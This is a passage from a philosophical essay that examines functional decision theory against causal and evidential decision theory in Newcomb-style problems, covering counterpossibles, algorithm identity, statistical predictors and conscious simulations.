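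These look like improvements, but the possible reading also undermines some of FDT's recommendations. In the prisoner's dilemma where two students independently wrote the same algorithm, one student would still have written his program if the other's agent had run a different one. So on this reading neither agent has a reason to cooperate, which is Barnett's conclusion but not that of Yudkowsky and Soares. A forecast made before Fiona's birth raises the same difficulty, because it would stay the same if we gave her a different procedure and left the earlier past alone. The possible reading therefore brings FDT much closer to Barnett's policy-based theory. Defenders who want identical programs to vary together for purely logical reasons need the impossible reading.

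### Agents who know their own code

Kocurek accepts that some agents may satisfy Counterfactual Robustness. A person might learn her decision procedure from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The most important case is an artificial agent that can read its own source code, since Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for such agents. Kocurek leaves open which account of counterpossibles these agents should use.

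An AI that has read its own code may not need the impossible supposition that this code gives a different output. It can suppose that its programmer wrote something else, just as Ann, who knows that she lives at number 37, can suppose that she lives at number 38. It needs the impossible supposition if it wants to hold the code fixed and ask what would follow from a different output, for example because independently written copies are already running elsewhere.

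Kocurek's second answer for these cases is that philosophers already have several theories of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to ours. Others extend causal models to include facts that couldn't have been otherwise, as the graphs in FDT do. Kocurek favors an approach he developed with Ethan Jerzak, which treats an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. Someone who says "If Pluto were still a planet, there would be nine planets" is asking us to use the word "planet" differently, not to imagine a different solar system.

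He uses this idea to answer the worry about probability. A theorist who describes someone else's beliefs can use the word "not" in her own sense or in that person's sense. The distinction matters if the person is an intuitionist, for example, a logician who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or not true. Theorists state the axioms of probability in their own language. An agent who supposes a contradiction may give "A and not A" a probability of 1 in her altered sense of "not", but it has a probability of 0 in the theorist's sense, so her probabilities still obey the axioms.

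This shows that Fiona's supposition can be coherent, but she also needs to know what else would be different if it were true. Kocurek proposes that she consider alternative interpretations that make the supposition true in various possible worlds, and check whether the opaque box is empty there. There are a vast number of these interpretations, and he concedes that which ones are reasonable depends on the context. Fiona wants one that changes her procedure's output and the predictor's model of it together. A two-boxer can propose one that changes only the output in Fiona's head, and the theory of counterpossibles doesn't rule it out.

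Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or rankings work best by trying them in typical situations and seeing how much utility each one yields. But the designers would first have to decide how to measure utility, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that too.

### Which algorithm is a machine running?

Even with a complete theory of counterpossibles, Fiona would need to know which physical systems compute her function. MacAskill thinks there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator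 is physically identical in both cases.

MacAskill concludes that even if the predictor simulates Fiona, whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how we interpret its symbols. She should take one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

The calculator example doesn't quite establish this. Subjunctive dependence requires two systems to vary together, but they don't have to show the same symbols. If the sum had been different, both displays would have been different, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, a simulation might print a minus sign for one-boxing, and the predictor would still fill the box correctly if she knew how to read the output.

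MacAskill has a more general version of the argument that is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if we can map its states onto the algorithm's steps. If any mapping is allowed, very many processes run very many algorithms. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the steps of FDT. Fiona would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her output when she evaluates her options, and those changes could matter far more than the money in the boxes.

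Defenders of FDT could require a mapping to also work for inputs the process has never received. A good simulation of Fiona passes this test, because it would do what she would do if given a different problem. An economy that happened to match her reasoning once would almost certainly fail. This test would exclude the most absurd cases. However, Newcomb's predictor might have a model that matches Fiona for most inputs but not all, and the test doesn't determine whether that is enough.

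### How similar is similar enough?

Levinstein and Soares admit that they have no full account of how a prediction depends on a decision procedure. In a note in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they suggest that the agent can partly infer the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. But in the smoking lesion problem, conditional probabilities also connect smoking with the lesion, a connection that FDT is supposed to ignore.

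MacAskill argues that any dividing line would have implausible results. Suppose a physical process S, something like the lesion, tends to cause people to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because no one predicts anything. Now suppose instead that someone examines S, sees that it will make a person take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing. He asks why it should matter that the effect of S passes through another person, and whether it would still matter if that person barely understood what she was doing.

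Defenders of FDT don't have to accept this first version. The predictor in Levinstein and Soares's eye-color case is a person, and FDT still recommends taking both boxes. Its defenders care whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure, not whether anyone makes a forecast. MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. He imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated, until it resembles a predictor reasoning about the agent. Somewhere in the series, FDT switches from recommending two boxes to recommending one, even though each case differs only slightly from the one before.

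How bad this is depends on whether the dependence comes in degrees. Let s be the probability that the forecast varies with Fiona's output, so that the box is full if she outputs "one box" and empty otherwise. With probability 1 − s, the forecast doesn't depend on her output, and the box is full with probability p whatever she does. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000s + 1,000,000p(1 − s)

U(both boxes) = 1,000s + (1,000,000p + 1,000)(1 − s)

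One-boxing is better by 1,000,000s − 1,000 dollars, so Fiona should take one box if s is greater than 0.001. As s rises from 0 to 1, the advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly from −$1,000 to $999,000. Her choice flips at 0.001, but the two options are equally good there. EDT has a similar threshold when the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, and few people find that puzzling.

MacAskill's objection is therefore serious for a version of FDT on which a forecast depends on the agent's procedure either completely or not at all. On that version, a tiny physical change could alter the advantage of one-boxing by a million dollars. To use the gradual version, defenders must explain what s measures. It could measure Fiona's uncertainty about which graph is correct, which Levinstein and Soares already allow for. But if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about which algorithm a system runs, Fiona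 has nothing to be uncertain about. Alternatively, s could measure a degree of similarity, but defenders would then have to define that similarity.

Even slight similarity is enough when the stakes are so unequal. If the transparent box held $500,000 instead of $1,000, Fiona would need s to be greater than one half.

### Theories that don't mention algorithms

Resolute choice and cohesive theory avoid the problems about impossible suppositions and algorithms. In both, an agent supposes only that she follows a plan or strategy she could really follow, and neither requires determining whether two systems run the same algorithm.

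They have to explain instead how the forecast is related to the plan or strategy. Cohesive theory can treat this relation as either causal or evidential. Both kinds of relation are familiar, but neither version of the theory agrees with FDT on both smoking and forecasts made before the agent's birth.

### Predictors who don't model anyone's reasoning

Many predictors wouldn't need to know anything about the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill suggests that a predictor might rely on the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or on how the agent has behaved in the past. She might even have painted the transparent box the agent's favorite color, knowing that he will find it hard to leave behind. She needs to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill thinks that the vast majority of possible predictors are like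 this, and that FDT would treat their success as a mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing. So FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most instances of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

According to MacAskill, Abram Demski replies that FDT's defenders could accept this and take both boxes in these cases. Levinstein and Soares already do this with the eye-color predictor. MacAskill answers that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because people who favor one-boxing don't seem to care whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

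His examples are not ideal for this point. If Fiona knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor looked only at nationality, even EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does with eye color. But in the standard problem, the agent doesn't know how the predictor works. Under FDT, Fiona takes one box if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the forecast depends on her reasoning. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing only when the agent is almost sure that the forecast doesn't depend on her reasoning.

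Predictors who rely on past behavior are more complicated. If the predictor watched Fiona take one box in an earlier Newcomb problem, that choice was an output of the same procedure, so it seems to depend on what the procedure returns now. If the predictor only saw her return a lost wallet, that act may or may not depend on what the procedure returns now. The answer depends on whether she can hold fixed her output in other problems, a question Schwarz raised.

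Levinstein and Soares also give an example in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that is hard to reconcile with their treatment of eye color. They allow that Death might look up your location in an appointment book, without needing to understand how you think. They say that if you believe the book is reliable, what it lists depends on your decision procedure. But a predictor who uses eye color may also be reliable. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and 99% of everyone else takes one, she will be right 99% of the time.

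The difference might be that the book would have been right whatever you had decided, whereas the eye-color predictor would have been wrong about a blue-eyed person who decided to take one box. But a causal decision theorist denies that the book would have been right if you had gone to the other city, since somebody wrote it long ago. To convince her, defenders of FDT would have to explain how the book came to be right about you, but the story doesn't include that explanation.

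### A predictor that someone could build

The best test is a predictor that uses features the agent doesn't know she has. In his August 2026 paper, Neal describes in detail how to build one with current technology.

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories. One category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. The proportion of one-boxers only has to differ between categories, as the proportion of people who like popcorn probably does. The features that define a category don't have to cause anyone's choice.

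The predictor needs to know these proportions, and people's answers to hypothetical questions are an unreliable guide to what they would do with real money. He therefore convinces a sample of people that they are facing an accurate predictor, perhaps by bribing others to say that he predicted them correctly, and observes what they choose. Once he knows the proportions, he can make genuine predictions. In one of Neal's examples, there are two categories:

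| | Share of the population | Share who take one box | How often the predictor forecasts one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Second category | 20% | 55% | 100% |

If the predictor forecast the more common choice in each category, he would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. By randomizing some of his forecasts in the first category, he makes his accuracy 77% for both groups. Neal's other examples give accuracies of 71% and 94%. All of these numbers are invented, but EDT and CDT would disagree even at much lower accuracies.

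There is a little experimental evidence that such predictions are possible. Neal discusses an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), who told 40 people that a computer program, which was fictitious, had predicted their choices from their earlier answers about prisoner's dilemmas. Of the 40, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from those earlier answers. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

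EDT and CDT conflict here only if the predictor keeps participants from knowing too much. If Fiona knew her category and how often he forecasts one-boxing for it, her own choice would give her no further evidence about his prediction. But she may well not know her brain volume or which gene variants she has.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing by starting from the smoking story, in which almost everyone agrees that you should smoke. He then considers an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. If most people would take one box, he puts a million dollars in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise he puts it in nobody's. Participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who thinks she is typical will be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does, so EDT recommends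 taking one box. Yet two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, because either everyone finds a million or no one does. The usual argument that one-boxers end up richer therefore fails in this case.

In the version with several categories, one-boxers end up richer on average, but Neal thinks the reasoning is the same. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor might base his prediction on church membership, library records or bowling scores. Neal says that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the prediction, you would clearly take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that you should take both even without knowing which one is real.

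Arif Ahmed disagrees with this kind of argument. He holds that an agent who learns what connects her choice to the forecast faces a new problem, because her choice is then no longer evidence about the box. If he is right, it can be rational to take one box before learning this and both boxes afterwards. Evidential decision theorists can therefore resist Neal's conclusion, but followers of FDT mostly can't. Height, religion and brain volume don't depend on what Fiona's procedure returns, so she holds them fixed and takes both boxes.

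However, the predictor learned the proportions by observing other people. If some of them reason as Fiona does, her procedure's output also determines what they chose, and so affects the proportions. If changing that output would make her box more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to be full, she should take one box after all. In the impersonal problem, she should do so only if enough people reason like her to swing the majority. Even with a purely statistical predictor, FDT's advice can therefore depend on how similar other people's reasoning must be to hers for her procedure's output to determine their choices.

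### Predictors who have to simulate

Neal thinks this method can't achieve near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%. Some people's choices may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether a pencil breaks while they are calculating. He argues that to predict such people, the predictor must simulate their thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in. No one can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy.

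Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious. A participant who knows how the predictor works then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, as in the reply to Bomb on which the agent might be the simulation. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and wants the real person to get as much money as possible. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in a million dollars. Under CDT, the expected advantage of one-boxing is

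½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends one-boxing, however accurate the predictor is. Neal concludes that causal decision theorists can explain both intuitions about Newcomb's problem. One-boxing seems right when we imagine an almost perfect predictor, and it is right in that case, but two-boxing is right with an ordinary predictor.

Like that reply to Bomb, the argument fails if the agent cares only about herself or knows that she is real. Neal thinks such selfishness would be bizarre. He allows that a simulation might not be conscious, in which case he would advise taking both boxes, as he does for the statistical predictor.

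Neal finds that if the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority, the agent should take one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and otherwise take both. If only one of the four versions of the agent (the three simulations and the real one) takes both boxes, most of the simulations still take one, and if that version is the real agent, it gets an extra $1,000. On average, this policy earns eight cents more than always taking one box. An outside observer who could choose one probability for all four versions would choose the same number, so a form of FDT that allowed such random policies would agree with CDT here too.

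### What is left for functional decision theory

If Neal is right, CDT and FDT agree about predictors that run conscious simulations and, apart from the complication about others who reason alike, about predictors that people could build today. The table assumes that the boxes are opaque, that the agent knows how the predictor works, and that any simulation of her cares about the real agent.

| What the predictor uses | CDT | EDT | FDT |
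|---|---|---|---|
| A feature the agent knows she has, such as eye color | Both | Both | Both |
| A statistical category the agent doesn't know she is in | Both | One | Both, unless enough of the people sampled reason as she does |
| A model of her reasoning that isn't conscious | Both | One | One, if the model is similar enough |
| A conscious simulation that she might be | One | One | One |

In Newcomb's problem, FDT differs from CDT mainly in the third row. It also differs in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where both copies are real and each knows which one she is. Exact twins are only a thought experiment for human beings, though not for software. (Neal accepts that a predictor could duplicate a digital agent perfectly, but thinks it unclear whether such an agent should decide as a human being should.)

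How many predictors belong in the third row depends on whether Neal is right that very accurate prediction requires a detailed simulation. This seems true of people who could easily choose either way, but many people are more predictable. Anyone who had read David Lewis's papers could have predicted with great confidence, without simulating him, that he would take both boxes, and someone who had read Fiona's defense of FDT could predict as confidently that she would take one.

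The forecast about Fiona seems to depend on her decision procedure, since she would presumably have written something else if that procedure had returned "both boxes". But a predictor who knows only that she studied philosophy also relies on a trace of how she reasons, though a much fainter one. Until defenders of FDT can say how strong the trace must be for a prediction to depend on her procedure, their advice will be least certain for the kind of predictor about which they and causal decision theorists disagree.
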